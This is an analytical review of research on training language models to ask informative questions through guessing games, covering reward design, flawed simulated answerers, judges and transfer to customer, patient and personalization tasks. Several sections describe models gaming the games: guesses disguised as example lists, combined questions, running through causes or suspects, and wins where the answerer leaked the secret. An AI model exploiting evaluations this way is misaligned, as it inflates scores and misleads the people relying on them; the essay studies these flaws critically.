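There is good reason to think the outcome reward mattered. Much of the visible change in the 7-billion-parameter model was that it guessed more readily, and a reward for information does little to encourage guessing. If fifteen equally likely candidates remain, naming one of them is worth only 0.35 bits. If only one remains, naming it is worth nothing, since the questioner already knows the answer. An outcome reward is largest at that point. Hartmann and colleagues leave separating the effects of the two rewards to future work, so their results don't establish how much the information reward contributed.

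But an outcome reward is not always necessary, since AR-BED raised the success rate without one. Even its version without reasoning improved results on animals, while ASIG's information reward failed to do so with the same Gemma model. Neither of these versions used reasoning or an outcome reward, so the difference most likely comes from the source of the estimates. AR-BED used GPT-5, which has more knowledge of animals than Gemma, and a fixed list of 200 animals, which covers more than the fifteen names Gemma generates for ASIG.

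The Gemma model trained with ASIG's information reward did substantially better when it reasoned before asking. It still did worse than AR-BED on animals, plants and countries, and about as well on celebrities. Reasoning had harmed the untrained model, so the model evidently learned something from this training, even though the training made no difference when the model answered without reasoning first.

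Training Gemma with ASIG's complete reward and Qwen2.5-7B with the information reward alone would settle most of the disagreement. Until someone runs both experiments, the doubling at 7 billion parameters is evidence for the combination of rewards, and AR-BED's lead is over a reduced version of ASIG.

### Rewarding questions that prepare for others

Like BED-LLM, these information rewards count only the immediate gain from each question, so a question gets no credit for helping later ones gain more. Kriz and colleagues tested a longer reward that adds the gains of the following questions, each weighted half as much as the one before.

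They first tried the idea in an artificial diagnosis task that clearly contains such a question. There are 32 diseases and three groups of eight tests, and only one group works in each episode. A further test reveals which group works but gives no information about the disease, so its immediate gain is zero. A small model rewarded for one step at a time avoided this test, and after five tests it had enough information to identify the disease in 30% of cases. A model rewarded over two steps (here with the second weighted at 90%) learned to start with this test and reached 75%, though it was slightly behind after one test, at 3% compared with 5%. Each figure comes from one training run.

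In Twenty Questions, the benefit was much smaller. Over three questions, the model with the two-step reward gained less than 0.02 bits more per question than the one-step model, which averaged about 0.48 bits. Planning further ahead also helped little. Choosing with three questions in mind left about 18 possible animals after three turns instead of 20, even though, when GPT-5 proposed four questions in the opening turns, the one with the highest immediate gain was also the best over the next few questions only 20–40% of the time. Most positions in the game offer a question that is good both now and later.

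### What a wrong list of secrets teaches

A reward based on a fixed list can only teach the distinctions that matter within that list. Kriz and colleagues showed this by training one model with a list of 100 varied animals and another with a list of 100 mammals. Both models were told to identify an animal.

For the second model, "Is it a mammal?" was worth almost nothing in training, because the answer was yes for every entry on the list. The same happens with the eight animals if the list contains only the dog, cat, horse and cow. The mammal question is then worth 0 bits, and asking whether the animal has hooves is worth 1 bit. A model trained on those rewards would learn to ask about hooves first, which is a poor start if the secret animal might be an eagle or a shark.

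| List used in training | Bits per question, animals | Success, animals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 varied animals | 0.48 | 41.3% |
| 100 mammals | 0.35 | 16.7% |

In a separate test with 25 mammals and 25 other animals, the model trained on mammals did worse than the untrained model when the secret was not a mammal. Training had taught it to leave out questions it would otherwise have asked. More surprisingly, it also did worse on mammals than the model trained on varied animals. Kriz and colleagues suggest that a varied list exposes the model to a wider range of features, which also help it tell mammals apart. The mammal-trained model's questions about plants, celebrities and countries were also less informative.

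The experiment restricted both the list used for the rewards and the secrets in the training games, so it can't separate their effects. Either way, the model received a consistent reward from a capable judge and still learned to ask bad questions.

Lengthening the list from 100 to 200 varied animals raised the success rate on plants from 28% to 41%, but raised it on animals by only two percentage points, or three games out of 150.

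Even the list of 200 has peculiarities that affect the rewards. It has twelve entries for tigers, including "Siberian tiger" and "Amur tiger", which are the same animal, and it counts "honey bee" and "honeybee" separately. Because every entry has the same weight, opening with "Is it a tiger?" is worth about 0.33 bits, roughly seven times as much as guessing any single entry. Tigers make up 6% of the list, but a person choosing an animal for a game would probably pick one much less often than that, and would hardly ever pick the Javan tiger.

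## How a game can be won without good questions

Most of the rewards described so far assume that the answerer replies correctly and recognises a win. Published transcripts show simulated answerers failing at both. Some of these failures happen regardless of what the questioner does. In other cases the answerer follows its rules correctly, but the questioner has learned to exploit them.

### Wrong answers

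Tajwar and colleagues show a game in which the secret is an orca. The untrained questioner asks whether the animal has gills, and the answerer says yes, although orcas are mammals and have none. On its next turn, the questioner notes that the animal "doesn't have gills", so it misread the answer and reached the truth by accident. If it had believed the answer and reasoned correctly from it, it would have started looking for a fish. Even with the correct fact, it fails to name the orca in any of four attempts.

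The same secret can also get different answers in different games. In one of the two honeycrisp games that Auzina and colleagues published, the answerer answered yes when asked whether the secret was a red apple "like a Granny Smith or a Fuji". In the other, it answered no when asked whether the secret was a red apple such as a Granny Smith, a Gala or a Red Delicious. Granny Smiths are green, so neither question has a clear answer. The second question was the seventeenth in its game, and earlier answers had already narrowed the secret to an apple, a pear or an orange. After the no, the model asked about oranges.

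Occasional random mistakes by the answerer may even be useful in training, because they reward a questioner for not ruling out a candidate after a single reply, and real people make mistakes too. Repeated mistakes are worse. Tajwar and colleagues set their answerer to vary its replies as little as possible so that they could compare models fairly, but this also makes its errors more likely to recur. A model that often plays against an answerer with a fixed false belief about orcas can learn that belief as a fact about the game, and would then misunderstand a user who knows better.

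A stronger answerer makes fewer mistakes but costs more per reply. Allowing a third answer, such as "maybe", is cheaper and would have suited the Granny Smith questions. But a "maybe" usually gives the questioner less information, so games take longer.

### A customer whose car keeps changing

Auzina and colleagues tested their models on a task in which a simulated customer complains that a car vibrates when idling. The cause is a worn engine mount. In one published game, the model trained with StarPO, which rewards only complete games, asks the questions. The customer first says the car is a Honda. When the model asks whether it is a Civic, the customer says it is a Toyota Corolla. One question later the customer says it is a Honda again, and after that a Toyota Camry. For the rest of the game, the customer mostly says the car is a Toyota when asked about Hondas, and twice says it is a Honda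 Accord when asked about Toyotas. The model uses all twenty turns without asking about the vibration.

The scenario doesn't specify a make of car, so the simulator had to invent one. Its printed prompt includes the fault, the solution and the latest question, but not the earlier conversation. If the simulator received nothing else, it had no record of which car it had already described.

Auzina and colleagues use this game to illustrate how the StarPO model gets side-tracked by irrelevant details. The criticism is fair, since seventeen turns went to the car's make and model. But the customer kept reopening a question that an earlier reply had settled, so the simulator also contributed to the loss.

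These models had trained only on Twenty Questions, so the contradictions affected a test score but not what they learned. Tajwar and colleagues, however, train on 628 customer-service problems, where a customer like this one would teach the model to distrust earlier answers and to ask again in the hope of a better one. Both habits are harmful with a real customer.

An answerer can also agree too readily with details the player invents. In a murder mystery from the same tests, a landlord in Bangladesh has been poisoned. The StarPO model made up a rival trader named Kazi and wrote that the victim's journal mentioned him. The answerer agreed and added that the name appeared in slightly different ink. The model then wrote that a key it had found belonged to a cargo shed, which it had also made up, and the answerer placed a ledger signed "p" inside. The signature pointed to Panna, the housekeeper,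 who was the murderer. The model accused her and won on its fifth turn.

Training on such games would reward a model for stating guesses as facts. An assistant with this habit might attribute to a user a request they may not have made and then build on it, which is a serious fault when the conversation is meant to find out what the user wants.

To fix both problems, the answerer needs a written record of the facts, a copy of the conversation, and permission to say that something is unknown or untrue. This makes every call to the answerer longer, and somebody has to decide in advance which details matter. No record can cover every question, so the answerer would still have to invent some details and stay consistent with them.

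### Clues the question did not ask for

In *Guess My City*, the answerer is instructed to be as informative as possible and to add a short piece of information whenever it rejects a guess. In the game where the secret city was Ujjain, the ΔBelief-RL model asked whether the city was in the state of Karnataka. The answerer said no, but added that the city was associated with the Kumbh Mela, a Hindu pilgrimage festival, and with the Mahakaleshwar temple. The temple is in Ujjain, and the model named the city on its next turn.

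If twenty Indian states had been equally likely, a yes-or-no answer about one of them would have given about 0.29 bits of information on average, far less than the extra clue gave. If training rewarded the question for everything in the reply, naming a wrong state would earn a high reward. The model could learn that almost any question works as long as the answerer volunteers clues.

Generous clues do less harm outside the game than contradictions do, because real people also volunteer information and an assistant should be able to use it. But they give the assistant less practice at asking good questions, which it needs with users whose short answers won't make up for a badly chosen question. Generous clues also raise the success rate, so a high score in this game is weak evidence of good questions.

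The clues are not always reliable. In another game with Ujjain as the secret, the answerer said the city was not associated with the Kumbh Mela in the same way as another city nearby, which points away from the right answer. In a third, it denied that the city was in India and then, one question later, placed it in central India. Conflicting instructions may explain the contradiction, because the answerer was supposed to confirm correct guesses about the country but never to name the country in a reply.

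A model can even win a game through clues after it has stopped asking questions. In another attempt at the Bangladeshi murder mystery, a model trained only by imitation began by examining the study. On its second turn, it repeated the answerer's description of the room almost word for word. After that it only commented on the case, but the answerer kept supplying evidence, including a journal page that incriminated Panna. On the seventh turn, the model said several times that Panna had access to the study and added that she was most likely to have poisoned the victim. The answerer accepted this as a solution.

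The simplest fix is to allow only a few set replies, as in Twenty Questions, but that removes the practice in interpreting free conversation, which is the main reason to use the city game or the murder mystery. Auzina and colleagues instead instructed the murder-mystery answerer to reveal only as much as the detective's inspection warranted, but the copied room description shows that this instruction was not enough on its own.

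### Wins that should not count

Tajwar and colleagues use the term "environment hacking" for games in which the simulated player gives a wrong reply or wrongly declares a win. Their printed example looks more like a misunderstanding than the deliberate attack the name suggests. The questioner in *Guess My City* guesses Santiago de Cuba, says that this is its twelfth and final question, although it has twenty turns, and asks whether it is right. The answerer says the guess is wrong, thanks the questioner for playing and reveals that the city was Camagüey. The questioner replies that Camagüey is a beautiful city and that it should have guessed it.

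A second language model, the judge, was supposed to catch such cases. After every turn, it checks whether the questioner has actually named the secret, and the program removes games in which the answerer declared a win by mistake. In Twenty Questions, for example, the judge must not accept "Does this company produce iPhones?" as a correct guess of Apple. In the murder mystery, the answerer is instructed to declare the goal reached after any final accusation, so only the judge checks whether the detective has accused the right person.

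The judge missed that the answerer had named Camagüey before the questioner did. The example prompts show how this can happen, since they give the judge the questioner's latest message but not the answerer's. In this game, the questioner's latest message named the right city, so the judge would have needed the rest of the conversation to catch the problem.

The researchers read 200 randomly chosen games that counted as wins, from the four tasks with a simulated player, and found environment hacking in three, or 1.5%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.3% and 4%. The rate may also differ in the training examples, because PAPRIKA trains on the fastest win for each secret, and for a difficult secret the only win may be a game in which the answerer gave the secret away.

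If the model trained on enough of these games, it could learn to announce that the game was over and wait for the answer. Nothing in the paper shows that it did. The trick is mostly harmless to a real user, who has no secret word to reveal, but it makes the success rate less reliable.

The answerer, GPT-4o-mini, could also make the opposite mistake and reject a correct guess, because it often treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities. The judge is instructed to treat the two names as equivalent, but its purpose is to remove false wins, so it doesn't correct a game that the answerer has wrongly allowed to continue.

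Judging every turn raises the number of model calls per turn from two to three, or from forty to sixty in a game of twenty turns. Giving the judge the whole conversation would make each of its calls longer. Tajwar and colleagues never saw the larger GPT-4o confuse the two spellings or reveal the secret, but they couldn't afford to use it throughout. The project's calls to commercial models had already cost about $20,000.

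### Guesses disguised as examples

Sometimes the questioner gets an easy win even though the answerer follows its rules exactly. In Auzina and colleagues' version of Twenty Questions, any question that contains the secret ends the game. Their model learned to ask about a category and list its best-known members in the same sentence, for instance by asking whether the word is a vegetable "such as, carrot, onion or potato". The smaller ΔBelief-RL model won its honeycrisp game by asking whether the secret was a sweet apple "like a Fuji apple or a Honeycrisp apple".

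Listing examples helps because the answerer now has three informative replies instead of two. "Finished" means that one of the examples is the secret. "Yes" means that the category is right but the examples are wrong, and "no" rules out the whole category. With the eight equally likely animals used earlier, four of which are mammals, the difference is large:

| Question | Chance of winning at once | Animals left after "yes" | Animals left after "no" |
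|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it a mammal?" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| "Is it a dog?" | 1 in 8 | – | 7 |
| "Is it a mammal, such as a dog, a cat or a horse?" | 3 in 8 | 1 | 4 |

The third question covers everything the first one does and adds three guesses without using extra turns. The rules forbid asking several questions in one turn, but a question with a list of examples still counts as one. Auzina and colleagues describe this strategy and call it optimal for their environment, and they may well be right. Their models' success rates therefore partly measure how well each model learned to list examples, but the paper doesn't report how many wins the strategy produced.

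Users don't respond to examples in this way. Someone asked whether they want a seaside holiday, for example in Greece, Portugal or Croatia, may say yes without wanting to go to any of the three. The examples might make the question easier to understand, but they don't let the assistant check three extra guesses in the same question.

Combining questions is a related habit that is more likely to annoy people. In the car problem, the larger ΔBelief-RL model found the worn engine mount in ten turns, but four of its questions had two parts. For example, it asked whether the spark plugs or ignition system worked properly and whether the customer had checked for error codes. The customer answered "No" and then had to explain that they had checked neither. The prompt required one question at a time, and the researchers used software to check for combined questions, but these four evidently passed.

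The simulated customer also makes it easy to win by proposing one cause after another. Its instructions contain the solution, and it must declare success when the model identifies the underlying problem. The ΔBelief-RL model won by asking whether the engine mount or engine block was damaged, which a real driver probably wouldn't know. Tajwar and colleagues' judge has a similar rule: if a car won't start because it is out of fuel, a suggestion to check the fuel level counts as a solution. This rewards some useful troubleshooting, but also rewards a model that runs through the likely causes.

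Stricter rules can prevent disguised guesses. When Auzina and colleagues tested *Guess My City*, they required the final guess to name the city and rejected turns with several questions or several candidate cities. LMRL Gym's grammar rule for Twenty Questions would also have rejected the list of vegetables. However, strict rules also reject some natural guesses, and somebody has to write and test them for each game. The rules also need to apply during training, because a check added only to the test lowers the score of a model that lists examples but doesn't teach the model to stop.

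### Questions about spelling

A question can divide the candidates evenly and still be useless in a conversation. When Cui and colleagues told a model to split the remaining items as evenly as possible, it sometimes asked questions like "Does this item begin with a letter from A-M?" They considered such questions unnatural and hard to answer, so they wrote a second prompt that told the model to avoid them.

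The answerer in these games has the secret word, so it can answer questions about spelling. If half the candidates begin with a letter from A to M, asking whether the secret word does yields one bit. Expected information gain therefore gives this question the same score as a sensible question about the object that also splits the candidates in half. In principle, a questioner with an alphabetical list of nouns could find any word on it by repeatedly halving the list, without knowing what any of the words mean.

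Asking about spelling usually fails outside the game. A person trying to remember a film title may not know its first letter, and the picture another user wants has no name to spell. A model that relied on spelling would have learned to search a list of words and would waste the user's few replies.

Forbidding these questions makes it harder to split the candidates evenly. Cui and colleagues report results only for the prompt that asks for natural questions. The table compares the number of questions used by an ideal strategy, which can always split the candidates in half, with the average number Game of Thought uses for the hardest secret.

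| Task | Candidates | Ideal | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common items | 136 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| Weapons, scientists, dishes and animals | 128 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 10.8 |
| Cat and dog breeds | 25 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Diseases | 100 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 10.5 |
| Car faults | 59 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 7.5 |

Cui and colleagues put the shortfall at around two to three turns, but their figures range from 1.6 to 5.6. Natural wording is probably not the only reason, because the method chose from just three proposed questions at each step. The figures still show how far practical questioning can fall short of the ideal, especially in diagnosis.

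The researchers did not see unnatural questions in the medical and car-repair tasks. They suggest that telling the model to act as a doctor or a mechanic may have prevented them. If so, briefly describing the role is a much easier fix than listing forbidden questions, although it can't help in a plain guessing game, where the questioner's only role is to find the word.

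## Transfer to simulated customers, patients and users

Users rarely ask an assistant to guess a noun, so training on guessing games helps them only if the model also gets better at conversations it has never practised, which is called transfer. PAPRIKA, ΔBelief-RL, ASIG and AR-BED all tested for transfer, mostly by having the trained models talk to other language models that played customers, patients or people who needed advice.

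### What a transfer test has to compare

A transfer test should compare the same model with and without game training, using the same instructions, simulated partner, turn limit and scoring. If both versions have trained on the game, the test shows only which kind of game training works better. Suppose a model solves 60% of customers' problems before any training. Learning to imitate example games lowers its success rate to 40%, because it gets used to asking short yes-or-no questions, and reinforcement learning then raises the rate to 55%. Comparing only the two trained versions would show a 15-point gain, even though the original model solved more problems than either.

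The test should also differ from the game in content and in form. The content is what the model must find out, such as an animal or the cause of a fault. The form is how the conversation works, including which questions and replies the rules allow and how an episode ends. Tajwar and colleagues trained their model on Wordle with five-letter words, then tested it on words of four letters or of six to ten. The trained model did better than the untrained one, but this is weak evidence of a general skill because the two versions of Wordle are so alike.

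A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to the quality of its questions, such as practice at long conversations. Tajwar and colleagues checked this by training the same Llama model on 100,000 conversations between people and GPT-4 from the WildChat collection. That model did poorly on all their tasks, which suggests that practice at conversation doesn't explain the gains from games. However, the researchers suspect that this training had damaged the model in general. If so, the comparison can't show what successful training on ordinary conversations would have achieved.

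### Leaving out one task

In PAPRIKA's leave-one-out experiments, Tajwar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on nine of their ten kinds of task and tested it on the tenth, then did the same with other tasks left out. They compared each trained model with the original Llama, which had not been trained on any of the ten.

The clearest published result comes from a task in which the model chooses among several buttons (five in the printed example). Each button gives a reward with a fixed probability that the model doesn't know. The best button gives one 60–70% of the time and the others at most 40%. The model has twenty presses and must then name the best button, so it should drop the weak buttons early and spend most of its presses on the most promising ones. Training on the other nine tasks raised the success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. The test used 100 random sets of probabilities with four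 games each, so the trained model chose correctly in 80 more of the 400 games, far more than chance would normally produce.

Some of this gain may come from formatting. In this task and five others, a program reads the model's answers and counts an answer in the wrong format as a failure. All six require the same layout, with the reasoning in one labelled block and the choice in another, so a model trained on five also learns how to lay out its answer in the sixth. Counting formatting errors before and after training would show how much this matters.

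The trained models also beat the original on the other left-out tasks in the paper's main results, though only barely at Mastermind. Tajwar and colleagues don't expect training to help with every task and acknowledge that it could make a model worse at some. They hypothesize that adding more kinds of task will strengthen the effect.

Customer service is the task most like an assistant's work, but the researchers show its leave-one-out result only in a chart, without printing the number. Given twenty attempts at each training problem, the original Llama already solved 96% of them at least once, compared with 84% of the secrets in Twenty Questions and 45% of the words in Wordle. Training could therefore mainly make it faster and more consistent.

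When the researchers left customer service out of the training set, the model still trained on Twenty Questions, *Guess My City* and the murder mystery. GPT-4o-mini played the other side in those games and usually played the simulated customer too. The model may have learned how to get useful replies from GPT-4o-mini in particular, which wouldn't help it with human customers.

These experiments also can't isolate the effect of Twenty Questions. With customer service excluded, the imitation stage has 15,714 example games, about 40% from Twenty Questions and another 16% from *Guess My City*. Guessing games are therefore the majority, but the remaining tasks could still be responsible for the improvement. One experiment in the main results, which compared ways to select secrets by difficulty, trained on Twenty Questions alone, but it measured success only at that game. Testing that model on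 customer service would show directly whether training on Twenty Questions is enough.

### A customer's problem as a secret

Even a large gain in customer service would be weak evidence that a model can find out what people want, because the task is itself a search for one hidden answer. In one of Tajwar and colleagues' problems, a refrigerator beeps continuously and doesn't cool properly, and the solution is to close a door that is slightly open. The model already knows that the customer wants a cold, quiet refrigerator, so it only has to find the cause. The judge's instructions include a sample message with two questions, whether the temperature setting is right and whether the doors are closed properly. Under the rules, the second question should be enough to win.

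Auzina and colleagues' car problem, a worn engine mount, has the same structure. Three versions of the 4-billion-parameter model try to help. The version trained only by imitation spends most of its first eight questions on the circumstances, such as whether the car is on level ground or has a manual gearbox. It then asks about the oil, spark plug wires, air filter, fuel filter, alternator, transmission fluid and suspension, and the customer rejects each one. On the sixteenth turn, it asks about the engine mounts, and the customer replies "Goal reached".

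The ΔBelief-RL version needs ten turns. On the fourth, it asks whether the vibration comes from the engine, and the customer says yes. This would also be a good question in Twenty Questions, because a yes makes the suspension, the wheels and many other parts unlikely at once. The model then asks about the oil, the ignition, the fuel system, the air filter and the transmission before it reaches the engine mount. The StarPO version keeps asking about the make of the car and never names a part.

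In all three conversations, car parts replace the nouns in Twenty Questions, and "Goal reached" replaces "Finished". Skill at this kind of search is useful to a company that handles breakdowns, and a shorter conversation saves the customer time. But the customer states the goal at the start, so the model gets no practice at finding out what the customer wants.

### Gains over other game-trained models

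Auzina and colleagues trained their models only on Twenty Questions, which avoids PAPRIKA's problem of mixed training tasks. They then tested them on four other tasks, each with a language model on the other side:

| Task | What the model must find out | Test cases | Turn limit | Simulated partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guess My City* | A city | 185 | 20 | Qwen3-14B |
| Murder mystery | The culprit | 50 | 20 | Qwen3-235B |
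| Customer service | The solution to a problem | 200 | 20 | Qwen3-235B |
| User personalization | A user's background and preferences | 1,000 | 3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |

For the first three tasks, the researchers report how much higher ΔBelief-RL's success rate was than that of StarPO, which rewards only complete games. The table shows these differences in percentage points and includes Twenty Questions for comparison.

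| Task | Lead over StarPO, 1.7B model | Lead over StarPO, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions (used in training) | 8.26 | 9.36 |
| *Guess My City* | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Customer service | 5.06 | 11.13 |
| Murder mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |

The ΔBelief-RL models also did better than the versions trained only by imitation. But all of these comparison models had trained on Twenty Questions, and Auzina and colleagues report results for the original Qwen3 models only on that game. Their transfer results are good evidence that rewarding each question prepares a model better for other tasks than rewarding the final guess, but they don't show whether a model trained either way does better on those tasks than one that has never played the game.

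The comparison with the imitation models comes closer to answering this, because it isolates the effect of reinforcement learning on the game. If the imitation stage did no harm, the improvement over those models is real transfer. But it may well have done harm, since its training examples were all single yes-or-no questions, and in the published murder mystery the imitation model soon stopped asking for anything. The original Qwen3-4B might have investigated the case properly. Running the original models on the same four tasks would settle the question and require no new training.

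Hartmann and colleagues nevertheless cite ΔBelief-RL as a method shown to generalize to customer service and personalization, without mentioning what the researchers compared it with.

The lead in the murder mystery is surprisingly large, about three times the lead at the game the models had trained on. The rules may explain some of it. The simulator lets the investigation continue after a wrong accusation. With at most five suspects and twenty turns, a model can accuse everyone one by one and still win, so a model that accuses readily has an advantage over one that keeps looking for evidence. Auzina and colleagues also ran no additional checks on this task, but they checked the other three for turns that combined several questions.

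The murder mystery can also be won without asking questions. The larger ΔBelief-RL model asks none in its published win, a case about a poisoned landlord in Bangladesh. It opens with a general plan to examine the study and review everyone's accounts. The simulator is instructed to answer vague messages with a brief, neutral observation, but it reveals much of the case at once, including the victim's journal, a stained cloth and statements from all the suspects and witnesses. The model comments on the growing evidence for three more turns and accuses the housekeeper on the fifth. The accusation is correct, but the win isn't evidence that Twenty Questions taught the model to ask better questions.

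*Guess My City* is a fairer test of questioning but closely resembles the training game. Auzina and colleagues attribute the imitation models' good results on it to this resemblance. Qwen3-14B also answered the questions in both games. ΔBelief-RL's lead shrank when each model had several attempts, probably because few cities remain once a model has found the country.

In customer service, by contrast, the lead of the ΔBelief-RL models over the StarPO models grew with the number of attempts. The ΔBelief-RL models therefore seem to solve some problems that the StarPO models rarely or never solve, rather than only solving the same problems more consistently.

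### Advice for a user with a hidden background

User personalization comes closest to what an assistant does when a request is unclear. The task comes from STaR-GATE, which Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues introduced in 2024 to teach models to ask clarifying questions. Auzina and colleagues rebuilt it with 1,000 new test cases and fixed a fault that had let information leak into the prompts. An episode runs as follows:

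1. DeepSeek-V3.2 plays a user. Its instructions contain a short written persona and a vague request, such as one for a good dinner recipe.
2. The model under test sees the request but not the persona. It can ask three questions, one at a time, and the simulated user answers in character.
3. The model writes a reply of about 100 to 150 words.
4. DeepSeek-V3.2 then acts as the grader. It reads the persona, the request and the reply, and gives a score from 1 to 10 for how well the reply suits the user's background and deals with the request.

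Replies score 1 to 3 if they are generic or irrelevant to the user's background, 4 to 6 if they are somewhat relevant, and 7 to 9 if they suit the user well. ΔBelief-RL improved on the comparison models by up to 15%. This is probably a percentage of the average score, in which case a 15% improvement would raise a score from 5 to 5.75, which is noticeable but still in the "somewhat relevant" range.

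The task differs from Twenty Questions in content and form. The model has to ask open questions, many different replies could earn a high score, and three turns are too few to run through a list of candidates. The comparison is again weak, because the researchers tested ΔBelief-RL only against other models that had trained on the game.

One published case shows how habits from the game can carry over to conversations where they don't help. The user, Keshav, is a taxidermist in Mumbai who asks for help with a budget that suits his financial goals. The instructions tell the model to ask open questions, but the StarPO version asks whether the goal is long-term or short-term, whether it involves retirement and whether it involves insurance. Keshav answers the last question with "perhaps". A player narrows down a secret this way when the answerer can say only yes or no, but Keshav could have told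 the model what he was saving for.

The ΔBelief-RL version does ask Keshav about his income and expenses, his goals for the next year or two, and how much he can save each month. When asked about his goals, he says he needs better security for his workshop and perhaps a new ledger, which he had left out of his request. Training on yes-or-no questions evidently didn't stop this model from asking open ones.

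It then made little use of the answer. Its final advice was to track expenses, save 10–15% of income and keep a separate emergency fund. This leaves out security for the workshop and would suit almost anyone with an irregular income. An assistant has to turn what it has learned into a useful reply, but Twenty Questions gives a model little practice at this because the game ends when the model names the secret.

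The grading makes it hard to know how much a higher score would mean to a real user. In the same case, the StarPO version advises Keshav to write his budget in a paper ledger, keep savings in a safe and avoid bank accounts. This fits the persona of a secretive man well, but it may be poor financial advice. A grader that mainly compares the reply with the persona could easily give it the higher score. Auzina and colleagues don't report the scores for these replies.

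DeepSeek-V3.2 both plays the user and grades the replies, so its mistakes may reinforce each other. If it plays a user according to a stereotype, it may give high scores to advice based on the same stereotype. The researchers write that the grader can refer to a reference answer written with full knowledge of the persona, but the grading prompt they print doesn't include one. Using a different model as the grader would remove part of this problem, and having people grade a sample of the replies would show how far the scores can be trusted.

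### Interviews with simulated patients

Hartmann et al. and Kriz et al. tested their models on MediQ, a medical benchmark (Li et al., 2024). The model starts with a brief description of a patient and a multiple-choice medical question. It can ask a simulated patient for more information, and the patient replies with facts from a case record. The model then picks an answer. Accuracy is the share of cases it gets right.

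The fewer patients the models interviewed, the more likely it is that a gain in accuracy is due to chance. The last two columns of the table show the standard error of each gain, roughly how much it would vary by chance, for two independent sets of 100 or 1,000 interviews each.

| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Standard error, 100 patients | Standard error, 1,000 patients |
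|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIG, 7B | 46.7% | 47.6% | 0.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| ASIG, 14B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.1 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| AR-BED, dermatology | 90.5% | 94.7% | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| AR-BED, other specialties | 84.8% | 90.2% | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.5 |

The ASIG experiment is well designed, but the gains are small. Hartmann and colleagues compare each model with its untrained version, the trained models had no additional medical training, and interviewing a patient differs from Twenty Questions in both content and form. But even with 1,000 patients, the 7-billion-parameter model's gain would be less than half a standard error, and the larger model's gain would be a single extra correct answer. Giving both versions the same patients lowers the standard error, because difficult cases then affect both, but it would have to fall a long way before gains this small became convincing.

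Hartmann and colleagues claim transfer only for the smaller model, and in their abstract they cautiously suggest that the learned strategies can transfer. A gain of 0.9 points could reflect a little transfer or none.

AR-BED's gains are much larger. The trained model made about 44% fewer mistakes in dermatology and 36% fewer in the other specialties. If each test had 1,000 patients, both gains would be more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. If each had only 100, the gains would be only slightly more than one standard error. The starting accuracies were also far higher than in the ASIG experiment, so the two groups' results aren't directly comparable.

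But AR-BED's training was much closer to the test. For this result, the model trained on medical guessing games in which the secrets were diseases taken from MediQ's own answers, so it practised telling apart the same diseases it later had to choose between. Kriz and colleagues nevertheless describe the result as transfer from Twenty Questions.

The trained model may also have picked up medical knowledge, because AR-BED's reward depends on a larger model's estimates of the answers. When a model earns a high reward for asking about a symptom that distinguishes two skin diseases, it learns something about the diseases as well as about asking questions.

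This may be a very good way to train a medical interviewer, since its developers usually know which diseases it must recognise. It is weaker evidence of a general skill at gathering information. A stricter experiment would train one model on animals and another on diseases that never appear among MediQ's answers. If the model trained on animals improved nearly as much as the one trained on diseases, medical knowledge would be an unlikely reason for the improvement.

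Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of how well a model asks questions. A model may pick the right answer from the opening description alone, or ask excellent questions and then misinterpret the replies. A more direct test of whether the questions had improved would be to count how many of the decisive facts in the case record each version obtained.

### Does transfer depend on model size?

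All four groups trained fairly small models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Their results differ on whether larger models benefit more. ΔBelief-RL's lead over StarPO was greater for the 4-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one on all three tasks for which the researchers give separate figures. ASIG's gains shrank as the model grew, on both MediQ and Twenty Questions.

The two patterns may be compatible. The smallest Qwen3 model won no games before it had imitated examples, so it may have lacked the knowledge to get much out of the training. ASIG's 14-billion-parameter model was already much better than the smaller one at guessing animals before training, so it may have had less to learn. If so, medium-sized models would gain most. But this explanation is based on four models from two generations of Qwen, and one group compared its results with another trained model while the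 other used the untrained model.

ASIG's larger model could also have failed to improve on MediQ because it lacked medical knowledge, which better questions can't replace. The AR-BED result fits this explanation, since AR-BED's model trained with diseases and improved much more.

Commercial assistants generally run on much larger models. Those models still have room to improve at the game, as GPT-5 found only about half of the common items in Huang and colleagues' test. But a developer can't infer from results with these smaller models that training a larger one on guessing games would make it better at helping customers or patients.

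### What the training might damage

Training that improves a model's questions could make it worse at other things. Tajwar and colleagues checked for this with six standard tests, comparing the original Llama with the version they had trained on all ten tasks. The figures for the trained model are averages over three repetitions.

| Test | What it measures | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
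| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in short conversations, out of 10 | 7.88 | 8.14 |
| AlpacaEval | Replies to general instructions, compared with another model's | 33.6 | 33.5 |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 33.5 | 32.8 |
| MATH (hard) | Competition mathematics | 24.6 | 25.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 84.4 | 85.4 |

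They conclude that the training did no noticeable damage, and the figures support this. The largest drop, 0.7 points on GPQA, is about half its standard error. The half-point drop on MMLU-Pro is larger than its standard error of 0.1, but few users would notice it.

However, PAPRIKA is a fairly gentle method, since it trains on a fixed set of recorded games with low learning rates. The researchers ran these tests because scaling the method up would probably mean switching to reinforcement learning with live games, which could change the model more.

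ΔBelief-RL uses live games, and Auzina and colleagues left out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. They report results only for information-gathering tasks, so a loss of mathematical ability or general knowledge would not have shown up. Training only a small set of added weights probably limits the damage but doesn't rule it out. In Kriz and colleagues' experiment with a list of mammals, game training made a model worse at identifying other animals, a skill very close to the one it was practising.

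Game training might also teach a model to ask questions when it should answer. Every episode begins with something hidden, so the model never practises recognising a request that is already clear. MT-Bench and AlpacaEval would probably reveal a model that answered every request with a question, because those replies would score low, but they are less likely to reveal one that occasionally asks for details it doesn't need. A direct test would mix clear and unclear requests and count the unnecessary questions before and after training.

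## How a user's goal differs from a secret object

The case for training on guessing games is strongest when a user wants one particular thing and would recognise it on sight, such as a film title they are trying to remember. Most requests lack at least one of these features, so different questions are worth asking.

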